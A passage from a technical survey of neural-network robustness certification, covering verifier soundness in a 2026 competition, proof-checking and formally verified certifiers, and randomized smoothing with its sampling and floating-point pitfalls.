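- The organisers compute the network's output with one fixed version of the software, on a processor rather than a graphics card. If this output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any certificate for the same case.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used to penalise another verifier's certificate.

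This protects correct certificates from borderline counterexamples. It also protects a false certificate when the only known counterexamples are borderline, and two contradictory answers can both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the fixed software also rounds. The rule makes the judgement reproducible, but a different implementation could give a different result in a borderline case.

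Eight of the thirteen verifiers in 2026 had at least one wrong answer in the main part of the competition:

| Verifier | Correct answers | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

These figures don't show how often each verifier was unsound, because the last column combines false certificates with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and Agate received no credit for any counterexample. SobolBox had only two wrong answers, but it received credit for only 204 certificates, down from 1,122. The program, the questions and the rules had all changed, so these counts don't show that its certificates became more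 reliable.

The other five had no wrong answers. Two of them, NNV and its successor n2v, include a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which a later section covers. Another, Vibecheck, came second overall with 3,108 correct answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A clean record means that no other entrant refuted any of the program's certificates, which doesn't prove that the program is sound.

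### Certificates that another program can check

A verifier can make its certificates easier to trust by writing out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues described such a verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer followed with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025).

For the 0.6 network, such a proof could consist of the two cases MIPVerify used to decide the question, one with the first ReLU inactive and one with it active, each with its lower bound on the margin. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that each bound follows from the definition of ReLU. It doesn't have to search for the right cases or run an optimisation solver, and it can do the arithmetic in exact fractions. A bug in the verifier's search can then make the proof fail, but it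 can't make the checker accept a false certificate.

The user still has to trust the checker and its description of the network. If the checker had the same average pooling error as auto_LiRPA, it would accept the same false certificates. A proof in real arithmetic also doesn't rule out rounding errors that change the deployed network's prediction. And the proofs can become very long, since they must cover every case into which the verifier split the problem.

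Zhou and colleagues note that proof production can test only the verifier that supports it. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof with every certificate as a long-term goal for the competition.

### A certifier proved correct in advance

Another approach is to prove the certifier itself correct, so that its individual certificates don't need checking. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray do this in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a precise statement of what it should do. They prove that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the given distance can change the predicted class.

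Their certifier follows the design of GloRo, the certifier by Leino and colleagues whose mishandling of ties was described in the first section. It applies the Lipschitz test from that section, with a separate constant L for the lead over each rival class. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it, which favours simple methods like this one. However, simple methods can be less complete, as the cautious Lipschitz bound for the 0.6 network showed.

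While building the certifier, Tobler and colleagues found that the flaw with ties was easy to exploit. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and GloRo will certify that input at any radius. The team found such inputs for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and colour photographs.

A second bug made GloRo calculate L incorrectly for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's predictions stayed the same, but GloRo's value for L became far too small. GloRo reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images GloRo had certified. Rounding also made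 GloRo compute L = 0 for networks with extremely small weights.

GloRo's method was unsound even without these errors. It estimates how much each layer can stretch its input by power iteration, which applies the layer to a vector repeatedly and measures the stretch each time. The estimate approaches the true maximum from below, so it can be too low. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone has a largest stretch of 2, but five steps starting from (0.1, 1) give an estimate of about 1.78. If this layer were the whole network, the certified radius would be almost 13% too large. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with a slower method that never underestimates the stretch.

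Dafny's proof rules out all of these errors, including ones nobody would have thought to test for. The user still has to trust Dafny, the statement it checked, and the compiler that turns the checked code into a running program. The statement describes a network that computes with real numbers. The certifier uses exact fractions, but the deployed network doesn't. Murray later exploited this difference by altering the biases of trained networks.

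## Randomized smoothing, a certificate computed from random samples

Randomized smoothing and SobolBox both treat the network as a black box, running it only at sample points, but only randomized smoothing keeps the probability of an invalid certificate below a limit that the user chooses. It can do this because it certifies a different classifier, which averages the network's output over many noisy copies of the input. This average can't change abruptly between nearby inputs.

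Start with any network, called the base classifier, and let f(x) be the class it predicts for the input x. Add noise η to x, where each number in η comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Different draws of the noise may lead to different classes. The smoothed classifier g returns the most probable one:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability of f(x + η) = c is largest.

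Let pA be the probability of this class and pB the probability of the runner-up. If an adversary moves x slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps almost completely with the old one, so pA and pB can change only a little. If pA starts well above pB, the prediction of g must stay the same within some radius of x.

### From differential privacy to an exact radius

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee of this kind. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record hardly affects the distribution of the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

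In the simplest version of their argument, the noise ensures that any perturbation within the radius changes a class's average score by at most a factor of F. If the top class's average score is more than F² times every rival's, the top class stays ahead, because at worst its score falls by a factor of F while a rival's rises by the same factor.

They applied the method, PixelDP, to Google's Inception network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network reached about 60% certified accuracy at a straight-line distance of 0.1, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. As far as they knew, nobody had certified a network on a dataset that large before.

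The smoothed classifier was always more robust than this argument could show. A second group used information theory to prove a larger radius, and then Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest one that pA and pB can support:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. By the theorem, for any base classifier, g returns the same class at every point whose straight-line distance from x is less than R.

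### Why the radius holds and can't be larger

Suppose the adversary moves the input by δ, so that the noise centres on x + δ. We know only that the base classifier returns class A with probability pA under the original noise. Many classifiers fit that description, and the proof works by finding the one that returns A least often under the shifted noise.

To build this worst case, we have to label enough of the input space A to reach probability pA under the old noise, while giving A as little probability as possible under the new noise. We should therefore start with the points where the new noise is least likely relative to the old. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

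e^((δ·(z − x) − |δ|²/2)/σ²),

where |δ| is the length of δ and δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies in the direction of the adversary's move. The ratio grows steadily in that direction and doesn't change sideways. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class A on the near side. This reasoning is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the statistical test that best tells two distributions apart.

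The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations ahead of x, and the move shortens that distance by |δ|/σ. Under the new noise, the probability of class A is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of any other class is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). Class A is guaranteed to remain the most probable class as long as the lower bound on its probability exceeds this upper bound, and solving that inequality for |δ| gives R. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

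The 0.4 network from the earlier sections is such a worst case. It predicts the original class whenever x is below 0.4 and the rival whenever x is above it. With σ = 0.5 and x = 0, the noise stays below 0.4 with probability pA = Φ(0.8), or about 0.788, so R = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is the minimum distortion that MIPVerify would find. With σ = 0.2, pA rises to Φ(2), or about 0.977, and the radius is again 0.4.

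The example also shows why no formula that uses only pA and pB can certify a larger radius. Another classifier might have the same pA of 0.788 and be robust much further out. But a certifier given only the probabilities must return the same radius for it as for the 0.4 network, whose prediction changes just beyond 0.4. Cohen and colleagues prove the general result that, for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB gives a smoothed classifier whose prediction changes under that perturbation.

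### Where the statistics come in

This proof uses the exact values of pA and pB, which are fixed for a given network, input and σ. A certifier that computed them exactly would be sound in the strict sense, with no probability of error. The theorem also holds if we replace pA with any smaller number and pB with any larger one, as long as the first is at least as large as the second. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier proved a condition that guarantees robustness with certainty, and then a version with a failure probability for use with estimates.

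Estimates are necessary because nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network. It is the share of the noise that lands where the network predicts class A, and those regions have far too complicated a shape. So Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies of the input (they used 100) and note the most frequent class.
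2. Run it on a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count how often it returns that class. Call the count k.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of the class.
4. If p is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step uses 1 − p as the upper bound on pB because the probabilities of all classes other than A sum to at most 1 − p.

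The bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value of p for which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, with the sum running from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The bound exceeds the true probability only when the count is so high that a result at least as high had a chance below α. Over all possible draws, that happens with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so at most one run in a thousand returns a radius within which g isn't truly robust.

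The second step needs a fresh sample to keep the error probability at or below α. Suppose two classes each have a probability of exactly ½. Each has a chance of up to α of getting a count high enough to put its lower bound above ½. If the procedure picked the leading class after seeing these counts, either class could produce an invalid bound, and the error probability could reach 2α. When the procedure chooses the class beforehand, only that class's bound can cause an error. Soundness holds even if the first sample picks the wrong class, because that class has a true probability of at most ½, so CERTIFY abstains except with probability at most α.

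Suppose CERTIFY is run on the 0.4 network again, with x = 0 and σ = 0.5. The original class is the most common among the 100 initial copies and appears 78,900 times among the 100,000 fresh ones, a share of 0.789. The Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.785, so CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.785), or about 0.395. The true radius is 0.4, so the certificate is valid and slightly conservative. A radius above 0.4 would require a count of at least roughly 79,210, which has a probability of about 0.1%. On a harder input with a count of 50,400, the bound would be about 0.499 and CERTIFY would abstain.

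The 0.6 network predicts the same class for every x, so all the noisy copies agree and k = n. The Clopper–Pearson equation then reduces to pⁿ = α, which gives the bound α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, 301 agreeing samples are enough to certify a radius slightly above 1. Intervals, DeepZ and the triangle relaxation all returned "unknown" for this network at radius 1.

### Predictions need their own error limit

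A user can't run g exactly either, because finding the most probable class also requires pA and pB. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure, PREDICT, which runs the network on n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. It returns the leading class only if two equally likely classes would rarely produce a lead that large, and otherwise abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most its own α. With 100 copies, two classes and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes.

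A user who certifies an image and later classifies an altered version of it therefore depends on two random samples. With α = 0.001 for each, the chance of an error from either one is at most 0.2%. The limit on prediction errors applies separately to each prediction, so over a million predictions PREDICT could return a class other than g's up to about 1,000 times on average. Errors were much rarer in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, where the error rate rounded to zero.

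An adversary can also make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. In the worked example, x = 0.39 is inside the certified radius of 0.395, and g still returns the original class there. But the probability of that class has fallen to Φ(0.02), about 0.508, so with 100 copies PREDICT will almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which class A remains clearly the most probable. Without this change, an attacker who only wants to send more work to the fallback, as in the availability attacks described in the first section, can succeed despite a valid certificate.

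### ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on noisy images and tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per image. At the time, no other certification method had worked on full-size ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracy for three noise levels, with the radius measured as straight-line distance and each colour value scaled from 0 to 1.

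| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single colour value from one extreme to the other, or change 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls from 67% to 44%.

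On CIFAR-10, smoothing with a 110-layer network certified more images at every radius than the strongest alternative Cohen and colleagues tested, a relaxation-based method by Wong and colleagues. When both methods used the same small network design, smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to Wong and colleagues' certified training, which constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. However, smoothing's guarantee has a probability of error, while the relaxation-based guarantee does not.

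### Why the method scales

Computing a smoothing certificate requires running the network once per sample. The number of samples depends on α and the radius the user wants to reach, not on the number of layers or ReLUs. Certification time therefore grows in proportion to the time one run takes, whereas the worst-case time of MIPVerify doubles with each additional undecided ReLU.

The certifier also uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any kind of layer. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that smoothing requires changes only before the input layer and after the output layer, and that the samples can be processed in parallel because they are independent. In practice, though, the base network usually needs training on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones will often misclassify the noisy copies.

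Some existing systems tolerate the noise without retraining. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, apply smoothing to deep perceptual hashes, networks that turn an image into a short code so that a platform can recognise re-uploads of a known picture. An uploader may alter the picture slightly to avoid a match. Their system, DualShield, adds noise to both the stored picture and the upload, compares them many times and takes the more frequent verdict. For matching pairs, it certified a radius of about 0.3 across eight unmodified hash networks. The certificate covers added perturbations but not cropping or rotation, and it treats the stored picture as fixed.

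### The certificate is for the smoothed classifier

All of these guarantees are about the smoothed classifier g and don't imply that the base network is robust. A user who certifies an image and then runs the base network on it once has no guarantee. The two classifiers can disagree even on the certified image.

The smoothed classifier g can disagree with the base network, as in this example based on a construction by Cohen and colleagues. Let the margin of class A be |x| − 0.613, which a network can compute with two ReLUs. The base network predicts class B between −0.613 and 0.613, including at x = 0, and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1, however, about 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0 land outside that interval, so g predicts A there. Given enough samples, CERTIFY will return a valid certificate for class A at x = 0, even though the base network predicts B.

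Each prediction by g requires running the network many times. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per photograph, reached 65% accuracy and abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Averaging can also blur the distinction between possible outcomes. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that predict the path of another car. If the car will either turn now or wait, the average of the two predicted paths is a path that the car won't take. The paper's method therefore groups similar predictions first and smooths within each group.

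Cullen and colleagues stress that the certified radius is centred on the image the certifier receives. If an attacker has already altered that image and g misclassifies it, CERTIFY can issue a valid certificate for the wrong class.

### Why smoothing is incomplete

The example above also shows how far the certified radius can fall below the true one. The middle interval never receives more than 46% of the noise, wherever x lies, so g predicts A for every input and its true radius is infinite. But pA at x = 0 is only 0.54, so the theorem certifies a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54), about 0.1. By adjusting the width of the interval, Cohen and colleagues can make the certified radius as small as they like while g remains robust everywhere. More samples don't close this gap, because it comes from the theorem, which uses only the probabilities at x and not the location of the network's boundaries.

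Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies return the same class, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's probability at α = 0.001 is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.81σ. This limit is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, just short of a radius of 1, and 1.91 for σ = 0.50, which is why the ImageNet accuracies in the table drop to zero. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million samples per image.

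CERTIFY also loses some certificates by using 1 − p as its bound on pB. Suppose class A has a probability of 0.45 and the strongest of several rivals has 0.20. With σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.18, but CERTIFY abstains because its lower bound on class A's probability is below ½. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) recovers such cases by estimating the rivals separately.

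Any of the rival classes could be the true runner-up, so the bounds for all the classes have to hold at once. The standard solution is to divide the error probability α by the number of classes, which for ImageNet leaves one in a million per class and makes the bounds looser. Delattre and colleagues show that dividing α by two, on the grounds that only two classes matter, is invalid, and that earlier work had made mistakes of this kind. Their method first uses a small sample to merge the rare classes into one group, so that α is divided among fewer bounds.

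They also enlarge the radius by using a Lipschitz constant for the base network, which adds some of the information about the network that the theorem otherwise lacks. This makes the method less general. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and bounds on it either take a lot of computation or are very loose.

### Maximum-norm perturbations in high dimension

Much of the earlier work limits the largest change to any single pixel, whereas the smoothing theorem limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. A smoothing certificate also gives a per-pixel guarantee. If an image consists of d numbers and each changes by at most r, the straight-line distance is at most r√d. A certificate with straight-line radius R therefore covers every perturbation that changes each number by at most R/√d.

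For a full-size ImageNet photograph, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 and √d is about 388. The 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 then applies to changes of at most 0.0013 per colour value, or a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 3.0 covers only about two steps.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) show in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that using a different kind of noise can't help much with these perturbations. Their result covers any symmetric, continuous noise that affects each number independently in the same way. For fixed σ, pA and pB, the certifiable change per number shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, just as it does for normal noise.

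The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the numbers in the image. When the noise in each number is independent, much of it cancels in the sum, which typically varies by about σ√d. An adversary who raises every number by r shifts the sum by rd, with no cancellation. Once r is around σ/√d, the shift exceeds the noise and the prediction changes. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the limit Kumar and colleagues derive for any such noise is about three times what Gaussian noise already achieves. Noise spread uniformly over a box does worse, with a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Kumar and colleagues mention that concurrent work by Blum and colleagues also found it difficult to extend smoothing to this kind of perturbation.

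These limits assume that σ stays fixed, but larger images can tolerate more noise. In an argument from Cohen and colleagues, an image's width and height double, and the classifier begins by averaging each block of four pixels. The averaging halves the noise, so σ can double without any loss of accuracy, and the certified straight-line radius doubles too. Since √d also doubles, the certified change per pixel stays the same, so higher resolution doesn't by itself have to weaken the certificate.

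*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a limit by Wu and colleagues in which the straight-line radius is at most 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For normal noise, that length is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension, which is more than 100,000 samples can certify anyway. This limit therefore doesn't force straight-line certificates to shrink as dimension grows, although the paper's title and similar ones can suggest that they do.

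The certified accuracy lost in the conversion is easier to judge on smaller images, because other certifiers have results for the same task. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so covering changes of 2/255 per colour value takes a straight-line radius of about 0.43, and 8/255 takes about 1.74. Cohen and colleagues' results at nearby radii put their best certified accuracy between 43% and 61% for the smaller change and at most 14% for the larger. Melis and colleagues' student networks, certified by a deterministic verifier, reached 65.08% and 35.84%. Those networks also benefited from seven more years of progress in training, so the certification method doesn't explain the whole gap.

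The limit that Kumar and colleagues proved applies to certifiers that use only pA and pB under a single noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests double sampling as a possible way around this limit. Double sampling also measures how the network behaves under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case classifiers that are consistent with pA and pB alone.

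## How likely a smoothing certificate is to be wrong, and the price of lowering that risk

CERTIFY can return a false certificate only if it overestimates pA, the true probability of the class under noise. At the usual setting of α = 0.001, it overestimates pA in at most 0.1% of runs.

These runs have the same network, input, σ, pA and true radius, and differ only in their random noise. Once a run has finished, its certificate is either valid or false. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate after the fact.

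The 0.4 network from the last section has a true radius of exactly 0.4 at x = 0. In 10,000 runs with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, about ten return a radius above 0.4, which matches the intended error rate of 0.1%. The rest return valid certificates. But someone who keeps only the certificates for radii above 0.4 will have about ten false certificates and no valid ones. So α doesn't limit the share of false certificates among those selected by their results.

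For a single run, the risk of a wrong certificate is at most α and often lower. Overestimating pA makes the certificate wrong only if the smoothed classifier's prediction changes within the claimed radius. In the last section's example with margin |x| − 0.613, the smoothed classifier predicts class A everywhere, so no radius can be wrong. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound also never exceeds α^(1/n), which is about 0.93 for 100 samples and 0.99993 for 100,000, so no run can overestimate a pA above that value.

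Voráček proposes a randomised version of the bound that uses the part of α the original leaves unused. When all samples agree, it replaces α^(1/n) with (α/w)^(1/n), where w is a random number between 0 and 1. With 100,000 samples, this raises the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to at least about 3.84σ in half of the runs. But in one run in a thousand, w is below α, and the interval then excludes every possible value of pA. The user can see that this interval is wrong, even though the procedure's error rate is exactly the intended 0.1%.

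### Confidence is cheap, large radii are expensive

When all n samples agree, CERTIFY returns its largest possible radius,

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this radius for two error probabilities.

| Samples (n) | Largest radius, α = 0.001 | Largest radius, α = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.04σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.14σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.95σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.60σ |

With 100,000 samples, making the error probability 10,000 times smaller reduces the radius by less than 6%. Solving the formula for n shows why:

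n = ln(1/α) / ln(1/Φ(R/σ)).

The number of samples needed to certify a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0000001 multiplies ln(1/α) by 7/3, so about 233,000 samples would bring the radius back to 3.81σ.

Increasing the radius is much harder, because Φ(R/σ) approaches 1 very fast as R grows. At α = 0.001, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples (Cohen and colleagues give a rougher figure of 100,000), 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes 7 billion. At the speed they reported for ImageNet, these samples would take about four minutes, seven hours and three months per image. A user who needs a larger radius will usually have to increase σ instead, which lowers accuracy.

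When the samples for an input show some disagreement, a smaller α also reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the last section's worked example, lowering α to 0.0000001 reduces the radius from about 0.395 to about 0.390. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

### Certifying many inputs

The 0.1% limit applies to each input separately, so over 10,000 inputs the expected number of false certificates is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. In the worst case, every bound fails with probability exactly 0.001 and every failure produces a false certificate. The chance of at least one false certificate is then above 99.99% if the runs are independent.

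The risk of false certificates hardly affects a reported certified accuracy. In the same worst case, there is less than a 0.1% chance of 22 or more false certificates, so the true figure is almost certainly within 0.21 percentage points of the reported one. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy for this reason, and found the difference negligible when α is small.

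It matters more to someone who needs every certificate in the batch to be valid. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Running CERTIFY with α/m for each of m inputs therefore keeps the chance of any invalid certificate to at most α. For 10,000 inputs and an overall limit of 0.001, that is 0.0000001 each, the last column of the table. The whole batch then has the guarantee that a single input had before, and the largest radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

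The union bound doesn't require the runs to be independent, so it still holds when a certifier saves time by reusing its noise. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that one set of 100,000 noise samples can serve for a whole dataset. Each certificate keeps its own error limit, but the errors may occur together. The expected number of wrong certificates among 10,000 inputs is still at most ten, but an unlucky set of noise samples could produce far more.

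A deployed system may have to certify an unknown number of inputs. It can give its k-th input an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long the system runs, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. With α = 0.001, the error probability for the millionth input is about 10⁻¹⁵, and 100,000 samples that all agree still give a certified radius of 3.39σ.

### Sampling again, or stopping early

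Suppose CERTIFY returns a radius slightly below the one a user wants, and the user reruns it with fresh noise, keeping the best result. If the input is not robust at the wanted radius, each attempt may have a 0.1% chance of certifying it anyway. At that rate, the chance of at least one false certificate reaches 50% after 693 attempts, and with enough attempts one is practically certain. The final certificate doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Trying different random seeds and reporting the best result has the same effect.

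Checking the bound after every sample and stopping when it is high enough is also invalid. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee covers one calculation, at a sample size chosen beforehand, and each extra check increases the chance of stopping on a bound that is too high.

A fixed sample size can be too large or too small. As Voráček explains, the first ten of 100,000 samples may be enough to show that an input can't be certified, and the other 99,990 are then wasted. Or all 100,000 may be inconclusive, but the certifier has already used its whole α and can't run another test.

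One solution is to plan several checks and divide α among them. A method by Horváth and colleagues checks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples, with α/4 for each check. Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain pA, so the user can stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval is still valid.

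Voráček's first construction updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and allows the k-th update an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). Between updates, the old interval remains valid. By 65,536 samples there have been only 17 updates, so the last one is still allowed an error probability of α/306.

A second construction uses an imaginary betting game for each possible value q of pA:

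1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each sample, divides all of it between "the class will appear" and "it won't".
2. The money on the correct outcome is multiplied by 1/q if the class appears and by 1/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The rest is lost.
3. If pA equals q, these payouts make the game fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.
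4. If the wealth does reach 1/α, the certifier rules out q.

The gambler puts a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) on the class appearing, where H is the number of times it has appeared in the t samples so far. Suppose q = ½ and every sample returns the class. The wealth after the first four samples is 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.375, and it passes 1,000 at the thirteenth, which rules out ½ at α = 0.001. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need ten agreeing samples, because (½)¹⁰ is just under 0.001. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires three more samples here. With 100,000 agreeing samples, using the test that can stop at any time lowers the largest radius from 3.81σ to about 3.65σ.

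Voráček tested how many samples the three methods need to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image can be certified at a given straight-line radius. The table shows the average for each method.

| Radius | Four planned checks (Horváth and colleagues) | Updates at 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

All three use far fewer than the standard 100,000 samples, because for most images pA is well above or below the value the radius requires. For example, 1,000 samples can distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with about a two-in-a-billion chance of error. An image with pA very close to the required value still takes a great many samples, and if the two are equal, the certifier may never decide. Using so few samples also depends on choosing the radius in advance, because finding the largest radius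 that can be certified for an input still takes a large sample.

Delattre and colleagues criticize how earlier work divides α among classes. Their criticism also applies to Voráček's work, but not to these tests, which bound only one class.

### Rounding can make every run wrong

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, and α covers only sampling error. Rounding can produce false certificates, as it can in the deterministic verifiers discussed earlier, but for a different reason. The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to a number leaves a trace of that number in the last digits of the result, so a network can detect which input a noisy copy came from.

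Voráček and Hein demonstrate this with a classifier for a single number x. It returns class 1 if (x − a) + a equals x and class 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255, or about 0.82. In real arithmetic, (x − a) + a always equals x, so the classifier always returns class 1. In floating-point arithmetic, subtracting a and adding it back can change the last digits of x. This practically never happens when x is a noisy copy of a, because x is then the rounded result of adding noise to a. For noisy copies of 0, the classifier returns class 1 only 46% of the time.

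The smoothed classifier therefore predicts class 1 at a and class 0 at 0, which is 0.82 away. But all 100,000 noisy copies of a receive the same class, so with σ = 0.5 CERTIFY returns a radius of 1.9. Lowering α doesn't help, because practically every run gives the same false certificate. Taking more samples increases the claimed radius.

The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes and built a classifier that compares its input in this way with stored test images. On 1,000 test images, its certified accuracy is 100% at radius 3, although each image has a counterexample within distance 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network, using the trick only near test images the company already knows. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected emissions tests.

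Their solution rounds every noisy colour value to a whole step before passing it to the network, which removes the telltale digits. The certifier computes the exact probability of each rounded value and draws the value directly using 64-bit random integers, instead of adding noise to the image. For an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that any value is drawn incorrectly is below 0.000004, and the certifier can detect the doubtful draws and count them against the class.

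With this procedure, the one-number classifier gets a radius of 0.6, which is valid. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds if the certifier reuses its noise and 31.70 seconds if it draws new noise for each image, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard procedure. For an ordinary smoothed network, the two procedures' certified accuracy on 500 test images differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so Voráček and Hein found no sign that rounding matters much for networks not designed to exploit it. The guarantee covers the classifier with the rounding step, so the user has to deploy that step too.

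*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports a much higher failure rate. Its attack searches for counterexamples just inside the certified radius, and reportedly succeeded against up to 21.11% of smoothing certificates on MNIST at α = 0.001. This is surprisingly high for an attack on rounding, since sampling alone usually puts the certified radius below the true one by far more than a rounding error. In the worked example above, the gap was 0.005.

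Jin and colleagues' success rates also depend heavily on which of their two tests is used. The more lenient test ignores rounding in the length of the perturbation itself. On linear classifiers for MNIST, their highest success rate was 23.24% under that test and 0.16% when they allowed for this rounding. The 21.11% is therefore weak evidence that ordinary smoothing certificates are wrong by amounts that matter in practice.

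Jin and colleagues propose computing the radius with interval arithmetic and returning the lower end of the interval. On random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate to zero. For smoothing, it would deal with rounding in the radius formula, but it wouldn't prevent the false certificate for the one-number classifier above, which comes from adding the noise.

### Noise that is not random enough

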